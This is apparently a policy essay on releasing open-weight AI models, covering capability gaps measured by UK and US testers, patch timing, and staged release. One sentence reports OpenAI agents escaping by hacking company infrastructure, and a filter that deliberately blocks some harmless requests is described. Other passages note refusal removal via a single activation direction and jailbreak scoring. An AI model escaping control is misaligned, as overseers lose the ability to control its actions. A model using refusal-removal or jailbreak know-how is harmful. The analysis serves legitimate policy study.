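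Thinking Machines argues that the people who do a job should be able to shape the AI model they use, because they know best what it should do. Every model reflects the assumptions of whoever trained it, and open weights let others examine and change those assumptions. The company warns that without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI could be limited to a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it.

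Kapoor and colleagues similarly object that a closed model's developer alone decides what behaviour is acceptable. They mention researchers who simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech, and needed models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed that speech.

### Which benefits need open weights

NTIA defines marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks, but its report calls putting numbers on either "extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Even so, parts of the benefit are measurable, and closed models can provide some of it:

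| Benefit | A possible measure | What a closed model can offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and local control | Work that organisations can't send to an outside provider | A contract limiting what the provider keeps, which the customer has to trust |
| Lower cost | Price of the same work, including hardware and staff | Low prices, if the provider has competition |
| Research | Studies that needed the weights | Access for researchers the developer selects |
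| Scrutiny | Faults that outsiders found and the developer missed | Access for auditors the developer lets in |
| Less concentrated power | Number of organisations able to adapt and run a leading model | Very little |

Cost savings are the easiest benefit to measure, but they are also easy to exaggerate. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions. A startup that builds on an open model avoids that expense, but so does one that pays for a closed model by the token. Openness therefore saves the startup only the difference between the cost of using the open model and the price of using the closed one.

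The benefit of open release to research is well documented. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are because they could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that they could remove refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity, which is knowledge that also helps attackers. A closed developer could give selected researchers the same access, but it would then be choosing its own critics. Open weights are not enough for all research. Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which developers of open models often withhold.

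Hosted fine-tuning lies between open release and ordinary hosted access, since customers can retrain a model while the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells this service, says customers get most of the benefits of openness and the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. The claim about benefits is plausible for a law firm that wants a model adapted to its contracts, but not for a clinic without reliable internet or for anyone whose main worry is depending on the provider.

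Reducing the concentration of power is the benefit that hosted access is least able to provide. Lambert and Xu say that Anthropic reduced the abilities of its most advanced model when people used it to improve other models. Customers can leave over such a decision if a good open model is available, and that possibility may restrain the company even if few leave.

Open weights don't remove the concentration altogether. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they will do much to reduce it among the few companies that supply chips and computing power. They add that developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback that helps closed models improve. Most organisations also can't train a leading model, so they depend on a few developers continuing to release weights.

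A fair assessment of an open release compares both its risks and its benefits with those of the models already available. If Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already available, another similar model adds little risk but also does little to reduce anyone's dependence on closed models. The new model may still offer something the existing ones lack, such as a freer licence, better support for a language, or an American origin for customers who don't want a Chinese model.

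An open release adds the most risk and the most benefit when the model is much better than every existing open model. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without saying that it is limited to such models, though their framework is written for the most capable open models, which are the least likely to fall within that limit.

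For such a model, the developer should list only the benefits that neither hosted access nor existing open models can provide. If the main benefit is a lower price, the developer can charge less for hosted access. If it is independence from a few companies, only publishing the weights will help, and the developer has to decide how much additional misuse to accept for it.

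## Estimating how long a capability stays restricted

Keeping a model closed can only delay others in building one that does the same things. The delay is useful if people use it to prepare, so it helps a developer to know how long it will probably last before deciding to restrict a model. For hacking, most public estimates from 2026 put open models about four to seven months behind closed ones.

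### How a capability reaches others

Other companies may develop the same capability on their own, and doing so gets cheaper over time. Helen Toner points out in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. If that cost fell to a third each year, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. The hardware needed to run such a model shrinks too. According to an August 2025 analysis listed in *Open-weight models*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less.

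Distillation can speed this up. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to train a small LLaMA model to follow instructions.

People disagree about how much distillation contributes to today's best open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models on a large scale. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was, and Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect. Ball's doubt carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit from action against Moonshot.

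Leaking a model takes no technical skill. Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and intended the weights only for approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The more people receive a file, the harder it is to keep secret. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.5% chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. Meta itself published the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023, so the leak gave the public a model of this kind less than five months early.

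Theft is harder to estimate. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues described 38 ways to attack a model's weights and five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop an amateur, level 3 a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee, and level 5 a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. They didn't think a company could reach level 5 without government help.

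Outsiders still know little about how well companies protect their weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups but not states that specifically target the company, a standard roughly equal to RAND's level 3. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was also discouraging because, according to Uren, they hacked the company's own infrastructure while escaping. Nobody has reported that they copied any weights.

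Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed model theft by the end of 2025, but spies who succeeded would have no reason to disclose it. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so the developer would lose its lead over that government, but criminals would be no closer to having the model. A leak, by contrast, makes the model available to everyone.

### The UK's test of hacking ability

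The most detailed public measurement of the capability gap comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It used two kinds of test to compare two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. Of these, 18 suited a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

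In the other test, each model had to attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and each step depends on earlier ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

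AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The open models were also much cheaper:

| | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full attempt at the network attack | About $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (4.5) and $15.17 (4.6) | $6.12, against Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against Opus 4.5 |

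These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its costs may have differed. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if success were partly luck, but not if the model always got stuck at the same step.

The network attack is weaker evidence than the short tasks. AISI has only a few such networks, and when a model stops halfway, it's unclear whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The model also started with access to the network, which had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds there may fail against a well-run company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated how far behind they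 were.

A larger uncertainty was whether the gap would last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and by July no open model had matched them.

### Why other measures give different gaps

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

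1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results, then finds when a closed model first reached a similar ability. On its published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, one rated 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time.

The estimates below come from CAISI, Epoch AI and an independent programmer. Epoch AI's estimates include those in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The programmer's estimate is from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

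| Source and date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, on average | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
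| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

Even for a single model, GLM-5.2, estimates of the lag in general ability range from 3.4 to 6 months. One reason is the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Mythos Preview. Both scores are near the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference to show. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. An index that includes many tests like GPQA Diamond will therefore show a small gap.

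PortBench is also unpublished, so developers can't train on its questions, even accidentally. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test. A developer that relies on public scores may therefore think competitors are closer than they are.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose an open model comes out four months behind the best closed models, and the next open model arrives three months later. Just before the new one appears, the best open model is seven months behind. Someone who measures on release day will report four months, while the average over those three months is five and a half.

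Finally, models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. When GLM-5.2 came out, it scored 51 on yaroslavvb's measure, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. If closed models have just made a large jump, an open model may be only a few months behind and still unable to do what worries people most.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 came a month after GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use a flaw to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while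 the best models did so with 20 of them on average.

Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap. Moonshot offered it through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot built the model by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on three new networks with better defences. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* adds that the defences included real-time antivirus software. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, but neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

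Three successes out of ten isn't reliably better than two, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would still get three or more in about a third of such tests. But the two models are clearly similar, which largely settles the question AISI had left open in July. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and a comparable open model arrived just under five months later. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

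General measures are harder to interpret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models. On a different index, it scored 55 at its October launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, by three points. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

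The index had a new version, and companies had released better closed models in the meantime, but the model itself hadn't become worse. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Lambert put Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the new version in the low 40s. A decision-maker should probably ignore such rankings and look for a test of the specific ability that makes the model dangerous.

### From a gap to a preparation window

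Defenders can't use the whole gap. Suppose a closed model can find security flaws that no open model can. The people responsible for the software have to find the flaws with it, fix them and get the fixes onto users' machines before an open model gives attackers the same ability. The time left over is:

gap − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

The time defenders have to prepare runs from when they get access to the closed model until the capability is no longer restricted. If they need longer than that, users are exposed for the difference. A developer that gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives them more time without delaying anyone else.

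Firefox is an example of fixes arriving in time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser that month. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped the fixes in version 148 on 24 February. GLM-5.2, the first open model with about the same hacking ability, came out on 16 June. Finding and fixing the flaws took 19 of the 131 days between the two models' releases, which left users 112 days to install the update. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably needed only a few days.

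The calculation assumes that an open model can't find the same flaws until it matches Opus 4.6's overall capability, which may not be true of every flaw. Some attackers may also have used Opus 4.6 itself.

Fixing a networked medical device in a hospital can take much longer. In an invented example, the manufacturer needs 30 days to find a flaw and 90 to fix it and test the new version, because a faulty update could hurt a patient. Hospitals then take 180 days to install the update, since they have to take each device out of use. The total is 300 days, so if the capability stays restricted for 150, patients are exposed for the other 150. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

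The hospital would be completely protected only if the gap doubled or the installation time fell from 180 days to 30. Faster installation may be easier, and it would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Publishing a fix creates another danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of them on its own. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that open models can do this too, using GLM-5.3 at a cost of about $1,000 per Firefox release. In the hospital example, this danger would begin when the manufacturer publishes its fix on day 120, a month before the open model catches up.

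Mozilla usually keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it, to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But the fix itself reveals much of this information, so keeping the details private now delays attackers less than it used to.

Large numbers of flaws can also slow everyone down. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla has a large security team, but a volunteer who maintains a small program alone and fixes two flaws a week would need more than two years to fix that many. The people who install updates face the same problem. In July the developers of Linux disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and Uren suspects in a newsletter that AI found most of them.

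### Toner's argument for using the delay

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists in roughly the way they do nuclear material, by tracking chips, guarding weights and requiring safeguards. Toner agrees that advanced models could help bad actors kill thousands or millions of people, but she doesn't think restricting the models can prevent this for long.

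Her reason is that matching a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough soil, since soil contains traces of uranium. A ban on AI that can help make a smallpox virus would similarly start with a few data centres and eventually extend to home computers, becoming more intrusive and less effective every year.

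Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to make society harder to attack. They could help power and water companies improve their security against hacking, and guard against biological attacks by screening orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. She favours modest delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed for some months, as long as people use the time to prepare.

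Measurements since then support Toner's view of how quickly abilities spread, but they also suggest that the buffer is very short. Five months is enough time to fix a browser, but not to develop a vaccine against a wide range of viruses or replace old equipment in every hospital. Toner proposes starting earlier, when tests show that an ability is coming rather than when a model already has it. In 2025 she thought that this point had already passed for models that help beginners make known pathogens.

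She admits that her strategy could fail. Several new dangers might arrive together, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that act against human control.

### Could restriction buy more time?

Someone who finds five months too short might try to extend the period by preventing theft, limiting distillation or restricting chips. Whether a measure works depends on which route is fastest. Suppose competitors would need nine months to match a model on their own and six with distillation, and a thief would publish it after four. Stopping the theft would add two months and stopping both theft and distillation would add five, but stopping distillation alone would add nothing because the stolen copy would still come out after four months.

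Good security therefore keeps the gap from suddenly falling to zero, but can't make it longer than competitors need to catch up. Preventing that sudden drop is still a strong reason to invest in security, especially for a model far ahead of the rest.

Limits on distillation could keep a capability restricted for longer if distillation is how open models keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI both published posts about defending against it in the autumn of 2026. If Ball and Lambert are right, though, such defences will have little effect on the gap. The defences are also hard to apply, because a distillation request can look like any other customer's request.

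Chip controls are meant to slow independent development. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet the Chinese company Moonshot took less than five months to match Mythos 5 at hacking. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they have failed. Toner thinks chip controls can limit who trains the most advanced models, because that takes hundreds of thousands of chips, but can't limit who runs an older model on eight chips.

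Measures against China would also leave American open models available. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed models. If Chinese companies had published nothing, the gap on his measure would have been about six months instead of three. It might have been somewhat longer, because American developers also learn from Chinese models. Uren notes that Beijing is reportedly considering its own export limits, so Chinese releases may become rarer. Three more months would help many software companies, but the hospital in the example would still be exposed.

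### The cost of running a strong model

The computing power needed to run a strong model might give defenders extra time after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, labels it "8-bit". If every parameter takes eight bits, the weights need 2.8 terabytes of memory. Holding them takes three servers with eight H200s each, which would rent for about $117 an hour at the price given earlier.

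As with Kimi K3, a criminal group could afford that. Someone who doesn't mind a host seeing the requests can instead pay Moonshot $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that AISI spent about $42 on each successful attack on its test networks. A real attack would probably need more attempts, but even a hundred times that amount would be small compared with many ransoms.

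Cost matters more for someone who wants to attack thousands of targets around the clock, or who has very little money. Smaller models are lowering that barrier too. The programmer jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can already run GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, day and night. If Epoch AI's finding about consumer graphics cards also holds for hacking, an ability that needs a rented server today will be available on a gaming computer within about a year.

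## Widening access in stages

Developers who are unsure about a model can release it in stages, widening access as they learn more. OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company held back the full model because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. The company called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

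The smaller versions wrote less coherently, so they were less useful for such purposes. Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns, and four outside research groups studied the model. When it published the full version, OpenAI listed what it had learned:

- In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one.
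- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text.
- People on the forums had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had started building the tools.

OpenAI took the small rise in credibility from the third version to the fourth as a reason to publish. The rise from the second version to the fourth was more than four times as large. Comparing each stage only with the one before it can hide a large total increase, as it can with a series of open models.

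The detector wasn't accurate enough to rely on alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a site with a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that catches 95% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. OpenAI published the model anyway because it had never made reliable detection a condition.

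The lack of visible misuse offered limited reassurance. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that they could observe amateurs on public forums much more easily than governments or skilled criminals. For most of the nine months, the public also had only the weaker versions, which may have been harmless because they were weaker.

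In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published their own version of it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that withholding the model offered little protection because so many people could replicate it. The dataset they built for it was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

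OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August. One replicator, Connor Leahy in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Because of the Brown release, OpenAI's caution kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months instead of nine. By November, other developers had published larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

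### From smaller models to fewer users

Each stage of GPT-2's release was a different size of model, and OpenAI couldn't take any of them back because it had published the weights. Most leading American models now stay on their developers' servers, so an early stage usually means that fewer people can use the model, that it has fewer features, or that its safeguards are stricter. "Staged release" has therefore become a vaguer term, and two developers who both promise it may be planning very different things.

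| What a stage limits | Example | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | GPT-2, smallest version first | Works even if nobody can control the copies | A weak model's record says little about a strong one |
| Users | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations | The developer can vet each user and ask what they found | Early users differ from later ones |
| Features | OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, with an API seven months after the website | Harder to automate misuse | Delays useful products as well |
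| Topics | Claude Fable 5, with most hacking requests blocked | Nearly everyone gets most of the model at once | Jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Outputs | Claude Security, which returns flaws and suggested fixes | Users can't steer the model towards an attack | Only works for tasks that somebody has built a product for |

A developer can combine these limits. If the main danger comes from one subject, such as hacking, blocking that subject has little effect on other users. If nobody yet knows what the danger is, limiting the number of users is safer, because a filter can only block what its designers thought of.

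### Planning the stages

A staged release needs a plan that says what each stage limits and what would make the developer widen access, leave it alone or reduce it. Without such a plan, it's easy to treat whatever happens as a reason to continue. Here is an example for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | Widen if | Hold if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
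| 50 vetted organisations get the full model | They have fixed 80% of the serious flaws they found in the first month | Fixes are slower than that | An outsider gets access |
| The public gets it with hacking requests blocked | Nobody finds a serious jailbreak for 60 days | Someone finds a serious one and the developer can fix it | Someone finds a serious one and the developer can't fix it |
| The developer publishes the weights | – | – | Not possible |

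Sixty days without a serious jailbreak is a good reason to keep offering the hosted model, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe to publish, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. Before the last stage, publishing the weights, the developer would need to run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

"Serious jailbreak" needs a definition too. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak scores higher the more it adds to an attacker's existing tools, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort it takes to use and the easier it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other features.

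Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell shortly before that would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer could decide in advance to pause at level 2 and withdraw the model at level 4. The scale is only a draft. Anthropic would also be scoring jailbreaks of its own products, so an outside judge would make the scores more credible.

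The plan can set dates, conditions or both. A date lets customers and defenders prepare, but it may come before there is enough evidence to justify wider access. A condition avoids this problem, but a developer that profits from keeping a model closed can always say that the condition isn't met yet. A reasonable compromise is to set a date for the decision rather than the release, and to publish the reasons for the decision.

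Defenders need time within each stage to use what they have learned. The developer can give them a set period or wait until they have fixed a certain share of the flaws. A set period is simpler, and one slow company can't prolong it. Waiting for fixes protects users better, as long as it doesn't take longer than the preparation window, after which attackers will have a similar model anyway.

The length of a stage also affects what monitoring can find. If a dangerous failure happens once in 100,000 sessions and the early users run 10,000 sessions a day, there is a 75% chance it will happen at least once in two weeks and a 95% chance in 30 days. Somebody then has to notice it, which is more likely if the developer keeps records of use, though this reduces users' privacy. But if only criminals would trigger the failure and the vetting keeps them all out, the failure won't occur during that stage,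 however long it lasts.

At the end of a stage, widening access is the right choice if the tests could detect the danger and found none. Keeping access at its current level makes sense when the developer is expecting a specific piece of missing evidence. Reducing access is the hardest choice because people may already depend on the model, but if a developer rules it out, the stages only delay a full release.

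### Who makes the decision

The developer usually decides when to widen access. It knows the model best and can react within hours, but it also earns money from widening access, or from restricting it if scarcity makes the product more valuable. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, object that developers of open models decide alone, without shared standards. In 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, but within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without comparable evaluations.

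An outside evaluator has less to gain from the result than the developer does. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access to a model, arguing that auditors whom the developer selects may worry about losing their access if they publish something unflattering. However, the third party would have no power over a developer who ignored it.

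A government can bind every developer in its territory, and it may have secret information about threats. But it can also act abruptly and for political reasons. The order that led Anthropic to suspend its models in June 2026, for example, gave customers no warning. One option is to let the developer tighten access on its own at any time, but require an outside evaluator's agreement to widen it. Government approval would be needed only for irreversible steps.

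### Anthropic's path from Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company let defenders use it first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

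The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction. The main question was how much defenders would get done with their head start. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to an update that is also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for these show how much work follows the discovery of a flaw:

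| Step | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported and rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Flaws the maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the 530 had not gone through the checks above, because a few maintainers asked for unchecked reports. If the unchecked flaws were real and serious as often as the checked ones, the scan had found about 3,900 real and serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

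Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also thought its count missed some unannounced fixes. But it accepted that the low number reflected a real problem. Many maintainers are volunteers, they took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code are faster. In three weeks, customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source software was therefore short of people to check and fix flaws, and a longer period of restricted access would have helped only if those people could keep up.

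In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that developers had fixed so few flaws and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the totals for now. That reason also doesn't apply to flaws that everyone has fixed. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests did show a large jump, but they mostly measured how well the model could carry out attacks.

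On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. One week later, 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 to everyone. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to the Glasswing partners.

Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the older model as not capable enough to complete them. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Anthropic designed the filter to stop users from writing exploits or finding flaws that other public models would miss, but to let them repair known flaws and analyse malicious software. It deliberately set the filter to block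 some harmless requests too, and can relax this "safety margin" in small steps as it gains confidence.

After the suspension in June, access to Mythos 5 widened in two further steps. On 21 August, Anthropic let business customers use it to scan their own code through Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot talk to the model. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of vetted access, including access to the newer Mythos 5.1. People with an ordinary paid subscription can apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

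### OpenAI's trusted access and Z.AI's two-week delay

OpenAI also gives vetted defenders access that the public doesn't get. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme was already running in April 2026, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. It later gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, which they can use to look for flaws, study malware and work out how attacks were carried out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that such programmes also let the companies earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

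Trusted access can be useful in biology too, because a vaccine laboratory has to ask many of the same questions as someone making a weapon. But a head start helps defenders less there, because protection against a virus takes much longer to develop than a software fix. Trusted access to a biology model is therefore more likely to be permanent than to be a stage on the way to public release.

Z.AI planned from the start to finish with an open release. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It would use that time to test the model and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. By the company's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% on a test of exploiting them, well below Mythos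 5's 78.0%.

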